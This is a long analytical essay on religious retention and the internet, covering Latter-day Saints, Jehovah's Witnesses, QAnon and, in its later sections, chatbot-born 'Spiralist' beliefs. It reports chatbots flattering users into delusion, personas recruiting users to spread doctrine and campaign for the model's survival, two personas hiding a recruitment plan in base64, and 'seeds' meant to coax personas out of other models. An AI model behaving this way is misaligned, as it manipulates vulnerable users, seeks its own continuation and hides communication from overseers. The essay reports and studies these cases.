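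In 2016, the writer Jana Riess and the political scientist Benjamin Knoll used a commercial survey panel to reach a broader group, including 540 former members. Only about three in ten said they had left partly because they did not trust church leaders to tell the truth about historical or other controversial issues. More cited a conflict between their own values and the church's. Riess warned in a post for Religion News Service that no single study can settle how many people leave.

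Researchers can more easily understand why people left if they questioned them beforehand. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States*, published by the church's university, followed 709 young people who were Latter-day Saints in 2020. By 2024, 92 no longer were. Those who had seldom felt God's presence were more likely to leave, as were those who supported same-sex marriage or disliked the church's political positions. Being troubled by the church's history did not predict leaving once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

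Church history seemed to play a smaller part in samples that relied less on people who had sought out other doubters. But the three groups also differed in other ways. The young people had grown up after the church published its essays, so the facts may have shocked them less than they had shocked their parents. The study also included only 92 leavers, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The same researchers found that 13% of those who owned a smartphone in 2020 left, compared with 4.9% of those who did not. But only about 78 people, 11% of the sample, had no smartphone, so the lower rate represents perhaps four leavers. Young people who watched more online video also left more often. These differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for spiritual experience and political concerns. Phones may have weakened faith first, or parents who kept phones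 from their children may have differed in other ways.

Religion still matters to many people who have left, unlike the convinced unbelievers who dominate online discussion. The researchers sorted 527 adult leavers into groups, and 54% fell into groups for whom religion still mattered. Some had moved house or found the church inconvenient. The questionnaire did not list church history as a reason for leaving, although "no longer believing" could have included it.

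### Jehovah's Witnesses who doubt in private

Jehovah's Witnesses who openly reject the movement's teachings risk expulsion, after which most members, including relatives, avoid them. This makes anonymous forums especially useful to members who disagree privately. On Reddit and older sites such as jehovahs-witness.com, some users describe themselves as "PIMO" (physically in, mentally out), meaning that they attend meetings and may even preach but no longer believe. Others explain how to "fade", or gradually become inactive, which can prevent formal expulsion.

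These forums also circulate damaging facts. In 2001 *The Guardian* reported that the Watch Tower Society had registered with the United Nations, an organisation that the society's own publications identified with a beast in the Book of Revelation. The society said it had wanted access to a library, and withdrew. In 2015 an Australian public inquiry streamed hearings that revealed the movement had files on 1,006 alleged child abusers and had reported none of them to the police. Users also share more ordinary material, such as the thread *The 2020 Census of American Religion* (2021), which reposts a survey that put the median age of American Witnesses at 49.

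Forum posts can't show how often members leave, because contented members have little reason to write them. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, are more useful. Watchtower Documents' *Did You Know?* quotes Pew's 2007 finding that only 37% of people raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified with the movement, the lowest share for any tradition. Pew's *A closer look at Jehovah's Witnesses living in the U.S.* gives a figure of 34% for 2014.

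The movement was thus losing most of its children before the largest forums existed, and the forums' growth made no clear difference to the rate of loss. Many adults in the 2007 survey must have left before they ever used the internet. Worldwide, the number of Witnesses who preach rose from about 6 million in 2001 to over 9 million in 2024. The forums have probably made leaving less lonely, but it is unclear whether they have made it more common.

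### The newest retention figures and the general decline

People have been leaving ordinary churches too, so a fall in a new religion's retention does not by itself show that online criticism is to blame. The table gives the share of American adults raised in each tradition who still identified with it. *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest figures, and Pew Research Center's *America's Changing Religious Landscape* provides most of those for 2014.

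| Raised as | 2007 | 2014 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saint | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| Catholic | 68% | 59% | 57% |
| Baptist | – | 57% | 54% |
| Muslim | – | 77% | 77% |
| Jewish | – | 75% | 76% |
| Jehovah's Witness | 37% | 34% | – |

Smith and colleagues report that 0.6% of adults grew up as Jehovah's Witnesses and 0.4% had left the movement. They did not publish a new retention rate, and because both figures are rounded, they are consistent with a rate anywhere from 18% to 46%.

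The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also reports that retention among Latter-day Saints fell from 70% to 54%. Catholic retention fell by 11 points over the same period, so only five of the 16 points need an explanation specific to Latter-day Saints. The Latter-day Saint figure has a margin of error of four or five points.

The comparison looks different if it starts in 2014. Since then the Latter-day Saints have lost ten points, the Catholics two and the Baptists three. The CES Letter and the church's essays had appeared just before, so church history published online may have caused some of the Latter-day Saints' loss. But in November 2015 the church also barred most children of same-sex couples from baptism, a rule it dropped in 2019. The study of young people suggests that disputes like this mattered more to them than history did.

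*Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States*, which uses another survey series, puts the main fall earlier, with retention dropping from 76% in the 1990s to 58% in the 2000s and 46% from 2010 on. This series includes fewer Latter-day Saints than Pew's, which may explain the difference. Pew also changed from telephone interviews to online and paper forms after 2014, and people may find it easier to report that they have left on a form than to an interviewer.

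The internet can't by itself explain why people leave religions. Muslims and Jews have as much access to criticism of their religions as Catholics do, yet their retention rates have barely changed. The share of Americans with no religion rose from 16% in 2007 to 29% in 2023–24, but it levelled off around 2020 even though online criticism was as easy to find as before.

The reasons people give for leaving also look fairly ordinary. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, surveyed Americans who had left their childhood religion, whatever it was. Asked for their most important reasons, 46% said they had stopped believing its teachings, 38% said they had gradually drifted away, and 32% cited scandals involving religious leaders. A former Latter-day Saint who stopped believing and came to distrust the leadership has much in common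 with a former Catholic.

### QAnon and an author nobody has met

QAnon began on the internet, where followers could freely read criticism of it from the start. In October 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan announced that Hillary Clinton's arrest was imminent. The user signed later posts "Q" and hinted at having a high security clearance. Over the next three years Q posted nearly 5,000 messages, many of them cryptic questions that readers interpreted together. They came to believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers and would soon have its members arrested in a "storm".

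Nobody has proved who wrote Q's posts. In 2022 two teams of language analysts pointed to Paul Furber, an early promoter of Q, and Ron Watkins, who had helped run the board where Q later posted. Both men denied it. Most followers never met one another, though some went to rallies together.

Clinton was not arrested. Many followers expected mass arrests at Joe Biden's inauguration on 20 January 2021, but he took office normally. Baptist News Global notes that several later dates for Trump's return to power also passed without his return. Q stopped posting in December 2020 and returned only briefly in 2022.

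Belief in QAnon's ideas did not collapse. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), an American polling group, began asking about three statements in March 2021. PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon in the Post-Trump Era* (2022) gives the answers for all of 2021. The statements are slightly shortened here.

| Statement | Completely agree | Mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Satan-worshipping paedophiles who run a global child sex-trafficking operation control America's government, media and finance | 5% | 11% |
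| A storm will soon sweep away the elites in power and restore the rightful leaders | 6% | 16% |
| Things are so far off track that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country | 5% | 13% |

The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) explains that PRRI combines the answers and classes people who generally agree as "QAnon believers". PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* puts them at 14% of Americans in March 2021 and 18% a year later. FFRF, a group that campaigns for the separation of church and state, cites a later PRRI figure of 23%. America Magazine (2021) reports that a different pollster found 15% in January 2021, which is close to PRRI's March 2021 figure.

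None of the three statements mentions Q, however, so a person could agree with all of them without having read any of Q's posts. The rise may also reflect political anger more than faith in Q, since agreement with the statement about violence rose from 15% to 23% over the same two years. When Pew asked about QAnon by name in September 2020, only about half of Americans had heard of it, and a fifth of those, or roughly 9% of adults, thought it was good for the country. PRRI also questioned different people each time, so its figures can't show that any individual kept believing after the predictions failed.

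Some QAnon followers went beyond professing belief and committed crimes. In 2018 Matthew Wright blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with a home-made armoured truck and demanded the release of a government report that Q's readers were waiting for. He went to prison for nearly eight years. In 2019 Anthony Comello shot a Mafia boss dead in New York, and his lawyer said he had believed he was helping Trump. The campaign group Americans United says many followers joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Researchers at the University of Maryland counted roughly 100 followers who had committed crimes in the United States by late 2021, more than half of them at the Capitol.

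The link to QAnon is not always clear in these cases. Comello was judged unfit to stand trial, and many people at the Capitol who had never heard of Q came because they thought Trump had won the election. Even if QAnon caused all of these crimes, very few people were involved. If 14% of adults were believers in 2021, that is about 37 million people, or about 370,000 for each known offender.

### Easier to leave and easier to join

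The internet seems to have weakened closed groups, though less than their critics hoped. The release of Scientology's secret texts online did the group little visible harm for a decade. Retention among Latter-day Saints has fallen faster than among other Christians since 2014, but disputes over sexuality may explain this as well as online information about the church's history does. Online communities of former members probably help most in groups whose members lose a lot by leaving, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, but surveys show the least change in those groups.

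For loose movements, the same features of the internet help people join and stay. A reader of Q's posts felt he was learning hidden facts, found that thousands of strangers shared his suspicions, and gained a community that could replace friends who thought he had gone mad. Critics could reach him at any time, but he was free to ignore them. He had also given up almost nothing to take part, so he had little to regret when a prediction failed.

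Most of these people formed what Stark and Bainbridge classify as an audience cult. QAnon spread further in three years than the Unification Church ever did in the West, but Q could not choose who acted, tell them what to do or check that they had done it. Wright and Comello made their own plans, so they would have been of little use to an intelligence service.

Some followers later formed a closed group. Michael Protzman, a demolition contractor from Washington State, had built an online following by using number codes to predict that John F. Kennedy and his son would return from the dead. In November 2021 hundreds of people gathered in Dallas to see it happen. The Kennedys did not appear, but dozens of followers stayed on with Protzman for weeks or months, and relatives said that some had given up jobs, savings and contact with their families. They still had phones and could easily have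 looked up refutations of his predictions.

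## Belief systems that came out of chatbots since 2025

QAnon's followers interpreted messages written by a human, but in the spring of 2025 people began posting doctrines that chatbots had produced in private conversations with them. Many thought their chatbot had become conscious, and some tried to persuade others to defend its rights.

Far more people have grown attached to a chatbot without taking on any doctrine than have become converts. They treat it as a friend or partner, or rely on it at work, and would be upset to lose it. A convert accepts claims about the world, such as that a hidden force called the Spiral is awakening machines, and acts on them.

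### How a spiral persona develops

Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, gave these beliefs their name. In 2025 she searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were getting people to do. In *Parasitic AI*, a later article for CivAI, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI, she describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that claim to be awake, talk about spirals and recursion, and urge their users to spread the message.

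Most of the cases she found began in ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, a Romanian summary of an August 2026 report by the technology site The Verge, describes how a typical case developed. The user talked to the chatbot at length, confided something personal, and then asked what it believed or felt. Its answers gradually turned to its own consciousness, the rights of AI and the secrets of the universe. It then asked the user to help spread these ideas.

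A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. If a user asks what it is like to be a machine and welcomes a mystical answer, more mysticism becomes likely. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that emotional confessions and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved several models much further from their usual assistant role than conversations about coding and writing did.

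Flattery gave users a reason to keep talking to the chatbot. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, says in Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* that the chatbot convinces users that they are very special and among the pioneers of AI consciousness. Many personas called the user a "Flamebearer" and used "Flame" to mean the machine's self-awareness. They also described an "Ache", the pain of losing their memory whenever a new conversation began. Users called themselves and their persona a "dyad" and signed posts with both names.

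Nobody knows why so many unrelated conversations turned to spirals. Lopez asked each of several versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times, and mentions of spirals rose about tenfold over that period. She also got similar talk from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the earliest case she knows of, which dates from November 2024. Models evidently didn't have to learn these themes from Spiralist posts.

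Lopez found that the wave of cases began around the start of April 2025, more than three weeks before the GPT-4o update that some press accounts blame for it. OpenAI released that update on 25 April and withdrew it after four days because the model had become too flattering. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* places the surge in cases shortly after the update. About two weeks before the update, OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but the wave began before that change too. Memory and flattery may have helped to keep personas going, but these two changes don't seem to have started the wave.

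### What users did for their personas

Some users published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a spiral persona in other people's chatbots. A seed describes or imitates an awakened machine, which gives the model a character to continue. Seeds did not work reliably, and most personas appeared without them.

A "spore" is a collection of information about one persona, which a user can paste into a different model to make the persona reappear. Lopez found that users had moved personas from GPT-4o to Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. These users were no longer tied to one company's product, although the new model might play the persona differently.

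In about 30% of the cases she tracked, the persona led the user to take on a project. Users set up websites and discussion groups, wrote manifestos, or campaigned for AI rights, especially a right to memory. Many hoped companies would train future models on what they posted. Some also copied messages back and forth so two personas could converse.

Two of these personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits people can't easily read. Lopez decoded their messages and found a plan to spread the doctrine through three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two longer articles a week. Each recruit would get a title, such as "Glyph Seeder", and would start by pasting a seed into several chatbots and reporting what happened.

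The plan looks a little like the instructions the Guardian's Office gave its agents, but Scientology's officials had people check whether agents carried them out. Lopez gives no evidence that anybody followed the schedule, and the users who copied these messages presumably could not read them.

### What Lopez's numbers can support

Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit in 2025 and had come across many more that she had not written up. She estimated the total at between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The Verge later reported a figure from her of about 10,000 at one point that year, nearly 90 times the number she had recorded. To reach these totals, she had to guess how many cases were in communities she had not searched and how many users never posted.

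Even 10,000 cases would be few compared with the number of chatbot users. Fortune (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million daily ChatGPT users, which would mean one case per 10,000 users.

If the 30% figure applies to the 115 recorded cases, about 35 users organised something. The share among all users with a spiral persona was probably lower, because Lopez found her cases by looking for people who posted in public. Those people were more likely to start a website or a campaign than users who kept their conversations private.

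Lopez also worked from posts and did not interview a sample of the people who wrote them. Some may have been playing a game. Others may have thought that a persona could suffer and helped it out of pity, without believing much about the Spiral. Lopez thinks most spiral personas harm their users by encouraging false beliefs, mania or addiction, but public posts can't show how the users were doing in the rest of their lives.

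The posts didn't necessarily reach many people either, and many of the accounts had a smaller following than Dorothy Martin did in 1954. According to Adevărul, Lopez found that many had little or no interaction with others, and some seemed to write for a single human reader.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI twice withdrew the model behind most of these personas, which provides a rough test of how long the beliefs last without it. Accounts often confuse the two withdrawals.

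| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 10 August 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to bring it back, and paying users regain it within days |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will withdraw GPT-4o for good |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Planned end of the oldest version still available to software developers |

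Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports the promise to restore GPT-4o, and Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* quotes the January announcement. The developer versions are separate from ChatGPT, so a determined user with some technical skill could still use a form of GPT-4o after February.

In March 2026 Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since 7 August. She seems to have made that count in December, two months before the final withdrawal of GPT-4o. Paying users had regained access to the model months before the count, so losing it can't fully explain why so many accounts stopped. Some users had presumably got bored, and others may have read the growing press coverage of people who had become delusional while using chatbots.

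TechRepublic repeats The Verge's finding that Spiralist posts dropped sharply after February 2026, and adds that, according to Lopez, about half of her original accounts were still active. If this was a new count, hardly any of the accounts still active in December became inactive in the next eight months. If she was repeating her December figure, it doesn't show how the final withdrawal affected the accounts.

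An account that stops posting is also an imperfect sign of lost belief, because its owner may have moved to another site or kept talking to a persona in private. Even so, the number who had stopped posting by December is large for so short a time. New members of the Unification Church left more slowly, but most of them had to find somewhere else to live when they left.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

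GPT-4o's admirers have stayed loyal longer than many Spiralists. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese account of the campaign to save the model, describes how users flooded Altman's public question session in August 2025 with demands for its return. OpenAI restored it within days, which remains the campaign's only success. That September, some users noticed that ChatGPT answered emotional messages with a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure and continued the practice.

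When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal of GPT-4o, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune puts this at about 100,000 people. Campaigners replied that the 0.1% figure was misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

A petition to keep GPT-4o, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. A second petition, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it, collected 472. On 28 February 2026, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes. Attending the vigil is much better evidence of commitment than signing a petition, because it takes most of a day rather than a minute.

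The campaigners now ask for less. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation again asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. In October a longtime supporter proposed that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive. OpenAI had not responded to either request, according to ITHome. The campaigners had continued for nearly eight months after losing the model, with little prospect of success.

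It is less clear what they were loyal to. ITHome describes a study of nearly 1,500 posts that found some campaigners depended on GPT-4o for their work, while others valued it as a unique companion. Some autistic users had relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. None of these reasons requires a belief in the Spiral, or even in machine consciousness.

Some of the appeals are also hard to interpret because GPT-4o helped write them. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name "roon" said he had received pleas to restore the model and that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o". The senders cared enough to pass them on, but the emotion in the wording may not have been theirs. Lopez suggests that the campaign may teach future models that winning devoted users is a way to survive. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* cautions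 that the campaign is hard to link directly to Spiralism. Nobody seems to have counted the people who belonged to both.

### How people stopped believing

Some users recovered when a second chatbot disagreed with the first. One described on Reddit having believed for six months that an AI might be conscious. Then Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more direct and challenged ChatGPT's claims. The user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, and it replied that it had been trying to please. Other chatbots the user had been talking to also agreed they had been performing.

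Lopez points out that this confession may also have been flattery, since the user now wanted to hear that it was all false. The confession ended the belief, but it is therefore poor evidence of what had been going on in the model. Some of GPT-4o's admirers reportedly moved to the same version of Claude, even though it was more critical, because they liked its playful manner.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who was not a Spiralist, lost his belief in a similar way. For about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to think they had made a great mathematical discovery, until he asked Google's Gemini to assess it. His case suggests that one outside opinion can be enough to end such a belief if the person asks for it. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Human Line, a group in which people with such experiences support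 one another.

A failed prediction can also end belief. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small, whom ChatGPT promised a meeting that did not happen. The chatbot then drew her back in, apparently supplying the reassurance that Festinger expected to come from fellow believers. When a second promised meeting failed, she stopped believing and reread the conversations to find out how they had gone so wrong.

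Another Reddit user apologised for all his earlier posts and wrote that ChatGPT had been "inducing psychosis" in him. Such accounts, like the memoirs of former members of religions, leave out people who drifted away, so a blatant lie or a blunt second opinion may be a less common reason for giving up these beliefs than the accounts suggest.

### Crustafarianism, Robotheism and Leilan

In early 2026 a religion appeared whose declared members were AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* reports that Moltbook, a social network where only agents could post and humans could watch, opened on 28 January. Within four days it had 1.5 million registered accounts, according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*.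 An agent called RenBot then announced that it had become "The Shellbreaker" and founded a religion.

Crustafarianism's teachings treat memory as sacred and its loss as a form of death, which is similar to the Ache. But it's uncertain how much of this the agents came up with, because people set them up and can tell them what to post. The blog post *When Machines Dream of Gods* argues that humans seeded the content and that cryptocurrency traders had an interest in the result, but it is weak evidence by itself.

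An AI agent that posts a declaration of faith gives up no savings, friends or free time, so such posts are not evidence about human loyalty, however many there are. Some people followed Crustafarianism out of curiosity, but it would become relevant if people paid for it, organised around it or changed how they lived. It is unclear whether anybody has.

Robotheism is aimed at humans. Dylan Curious Newsletter's *AI, Religion, and the Rise of Robotheism* describes it as a religion run by AI that began as a meme and later gained websites, forums and a promised $300,000 for people who help convert others. The newsletter calls it one of the fastest-growing subcultures online but gives no count of followers. If the reward is real, anyone who recruits for Robotheism may be doing it for the money.

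An AI figure also had human devotees before the Spiralist wave. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reports on people who believed they had found mythological beings inside language models. One of these figures, Leilan, had reported devotees and its own cryptocurrency token. People buy such tokens hoping to resell them at a profit, so sales would not measure devotion.

### Whether any of these are religions

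Jacobs (2026) reports in *Spiralism* that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre sees the supposed new religion as the "ELIZA effect" rather than a real religion or cult. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Users confided in it and believed it understood them. On this view, today's chatbots produce the same illusion far more convincingly.

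Others compare it to a shared delusion, in which two people in close contact strengthen each other's false belief, but here one of the two is a machine. A review in a psychiatric journal in June 2026 proposed that chatbots mirror a user's language, give increasingly personal replies, and confirm beliefs that a friend might question. According to TechRepublic, the review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

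Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* reports a different objection from experts on cults, that Spiralism has no leader, puts little pressure on people and is easy to enter. It therefore lacks most of what Lifton and Kanter described. The similar language in thousands of posts also doesn't prove that the people posting share a faith, because the same few models wrote much of it.

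The best evidence of loyalty is the effort users spent on a persona's behalf. They built websites, carried characters from one model to another and kept posting when almost nobody answered. The Spiral fits Bainbridge and Stark's account of how a cult starts, since a chatbot produced the idea and some people accepted it, including its claims about a force woven into reality.

However, it is easy to overestimate how much effort users made, because the chatbot usually did the writing. "We are being used as copy and paste bots", one Reddit user joked. A user in 2025 could post a 5,000-word manifesto in a minute, while writing one in 1990 might have taken a week. Moving a persona to a new model or running a discussion group for months is better evidence of loyalty, since the user has to keep coming back.

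Pollak (2026) warns against studying only the people who become delusional. He argues that a far larger group has had something like a revelation or spiritual experience with AI. If he is right, some users fit a diagnosis, but most of the others had what people have long called a religious experience, whatever caused it. Such an experience counts as commitment only if it leads them to sacrifice something.

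Stark and Bainbridge's scale separates the cases better than the word "religion" does.

| Case | What people are known to have done | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of Spiralist posts | Read and sometimes commented | Audience |
| Buyers of Spiralist services | Paid for books, subscriptions or a special chatbot | Client |
| Users who ran Spiralist projects | Posted, recruited, and preserved a persona | Between client and movement |
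| The GPT-4o campaign | Signed, protested, and in a few cases kept going for over a year | A consumer protest, off the scale |
| Leilan | Devotion reported, token traded | Audience |
| Robotheism | Built websites and forums | Audience |
| Crustafarianism | Watched agents post | Audience |

A few sellers are known at the client level. According to Adevărul, Robert Edward Grant made a chatbot called the Architect that seemed designed to stay in a Spiralist state, and it later became a service called Orion Messenger. Others have sold subscriptions for $3 to $11 a month and books for about $20, but the number sold is hard to establish.

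The users who ran projects are the hardest to classify. Stark and Bainbridge expected the most committed people to belong to a community, but a person with a spiral persona could spend most evenings on the cause and never meet another believer. In SMARTmania, Zak Stein, who founded a group that studies the psychological effects of AI, describes language models as machines for making cults, even if the only members are you and your AI. Such a pair has no congregation to impose rules or notice when the human loses interest.

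These beliefs are all too new to compare with the loyalty of a spy or a monk. The first spiral persona that Lopez knows of appeared in November 2024, so even if its user still believes in it, that belief is less than two years old.

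## Whether an AI could supply what holds followers

Chatbot-born beliefs have no long-serving followers yet, so anyone who expects an AI to hold people as firmly as Cuba held Kendall Myers has to argue from human movements. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some invented doctrines have produced people who bore secret and lasting costs.
2. Researchers know well enough what caused that loyalty.
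3. An AI could supply those causes.
4. People held in this way would serve a cause as ideological spies did.

Even if each of the four premises is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

### Harari's warning and the replies to it

In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI might soon write "scriptures for new cults". In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he pointed out that religions have always claimed a nonhuman source for their holy books, and that a machine could now provide one. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to the version The Economist printed that April, called his argument more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare".

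Harari thought intimacy would persuade people more than scripture would. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after announcing in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari asked what else an AI could induce people to do if it could lead someone to risk a good job. Lemoine did make a real sacrifice for a chatbot, but he made it in public, and Harari gives no sign that the chatbot told him to.

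In January 2026, Harari told an audience in Davos that AI would "take over religion" because it could take over anything made of words, according to All Israel News' *Bestselling Israeli author Harari warns AI will become Scripture’s new master*. But words alone have seldom kept followers loyal, and most readers of the Urantia Book gave up little for it.

A theologian writing for Mind Matters (2026) replied to Harari that human thinking is more than access to texts and that only humans can be genuinely creative. Even if he is right, a doctrine doesn't have to be original to win followers. Cao Dai and Falun Gong combined ideas that most of their converts already knew.

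Scholars of religion mostly disagree with Harari about what to look for. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, notes that AI has no creed, congregation or membership, but thinks it can still acquire a kind of charisma, one user at a time, because it answers each person so directly. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, argues that AI has already become a religion through the way people talk about it, without anyone worshipping machines. Nathan Harrison-Clarke, in the University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?*, thinks AI is not a religion but easily takes on the authority of one. He mentions one deliberate attempt to found an AI religion, a church that engineer Anthony Levandowski started in 2017 and relaunched in 2023. It seems to have struggled to get going.

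These scholars are discussing authority and meaning, which an AI could have without anyone making a sacrifice for it.

### What human movements can establish

Invented doctrines have led some people to make sacrifices in secret and others to make them for many years, but people who did both are harder to find. Gerald Wolfe deceived the tax authority for 19 months before the FBI stopped him. Lu Suping has kept to Falun Gong for at least 23 years, but the police have known about her for most of that time. The premise is therefore sound for a few years of secret service but unproven for anything close to Myers's 30 years.

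The causes of loyalty are less certain. Researchers can list what loyal members tend to have, such as friends inside the group and a lot to lose by leaving, but neither Barker nor Galanter could have predicted which workshop guests would stay. People who can't predict loyalty will probably struggle to produce it deliberately.

A designer might not need a theory, though, if trial and error worked. A company can find out within days whether a change to its chatbot makes people talk to it longer. It would take years to learn whether the same change produced lasting loyalty, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. Trial and error should therefore be much better at producing heavy use than lasting commitment.

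### What a chatbot can offer a follower

| What holds people in human movements | What an AI can offer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A reply at any hour | Time and effort given up for the follower |
| A doctrine that suits them | Teaching fitted to one person's history and worries | A common creed that other believers share |
| Friends who believe | Simulated companions | People who visit, or notice an absence |
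| Housing and income | Nothing directly | A home that members lose by leaving |
| Family inside the group | Nothing directly | A spouse or children who stay behind |
| Other people's sacrifices | Stories about sacrifice | Sacrifices that the follower can see |

The evidence is strongest for attention and for doctrine tailored to the individual. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it covers attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot called a user's remark the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. These are logs of delusional episodes, so 37.5% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary conversations.

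Such agreement can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule with the help of a popular chatbot, whose default replies raised their confidence but brought them no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief.

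Fitting a doctrine to each user makes it harder to hold a movement together. An essay in The Conversation that welcomes AI religions predicts that their teachings will be endlessly diverse and will cause disputes within and between sects. Cao Dai had this problem when rival leaders held séances and received different instructions. With a chatbot, every follower could receive different instructions at home.

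Some people already accept a chatbot's company instead of a person's. Shipley cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Meservy, Broadbent and colleagues (2025) found in *Techno-spirituality* that some people who tried a religious chatbot preferred it to faith leaders, family or friends. Others distrust chatbots because they are so agreeable. In online discussions collected in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people contrasted chatbots' tendency to confirm what users want with religious guidance shaped by "lived faith".

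Simulated company might matter a great deal to an isolated agent. But Myers's wife had taken the same risks he had, so he knew she meant what she said.

A chatbot is weakest at making it hard to leave. Someone who closes an account keeps their home, job and relatives, unless the belief has already driven the relatives away. An AI could partly get around this by bringing its followers together, as Michael Protzman did with some QAnon followers. Its followers would then give one another friendship and shared housing, and they might be more loyal to one another than to the AI.

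### Henrich's theory of credible leaders

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has a theory of why a missing sacrifice might matter. Because people can lie, a learner who believed everything he heard would be easy to exploit. Henrich thinks people therefore look for the speaker to act in ways that would be foolish if he didn't believe his own words. He calls these acts credibility-enhancing displays.

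His standard example is a man who says blue mushrooms are safe to eat. If he eats one, onlookers have good reason to believe him, because he would be poisoning himself if he were lying. Similarly, a preacher who gives up sex or wealth makes it more plausible that he really expects a reward in heaven.

*Explaining costly religious practices* describes what Henrich's model predicts for whole populations. Learners tend to copy people who are numerous and successful, and they find a belief more convincing when its holders act on it, so a costly practice can spread together with the belief that justifies it. Unlike the signalling theory that Sosis tested, Henrich's theory is about why onlookers come to believe.

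Most of the evidence concerns parents. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies with more than 67,000 participants in all. Belief in supernatural beings depended much more on whether participants had seen credible religious acts while growing up than on their ability to understand other people's minds. But parents who fast and pray also teach religion and expect their children to practise it, so such surveys can't isolate the effect of the acts.

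### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

A machine can't go hungry or go to prison for its faith, so Henrich's theory predicts that it will make a poor preacher. Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested this in three studies, published in 2023 as *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*.

| | Kyoto | Singapore | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 398 visitors to a Buddhist temple | 239 visitors to a Taoist temple | 274 Christians |
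| Comparison | Sermon by a robot or a human, in adjacent buildings | Same sermon by a robot or a human, on different days | Same written sermon, labelled as by an AI or a preacher |
| Random assignment | No | Yes, by day | Yes |
| Credibility of machine and human | 3.12 and 3.51 out of 5 | Machine lower by 1.15 points out of 5 | 4.40 and 7.55 out of 10 |
| Commitment | 68% gave money after the robot, 80% after the human | About 27% less money after the robot | 5.41 for the AI, 6.41 for the preacher, out of 10 |

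The Kyoto robot, Mindar, preached a 25-minute sermon with special effects. Before the sermons, 39% of its audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's audience. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier giving, but the audiences may have differed in other ways.

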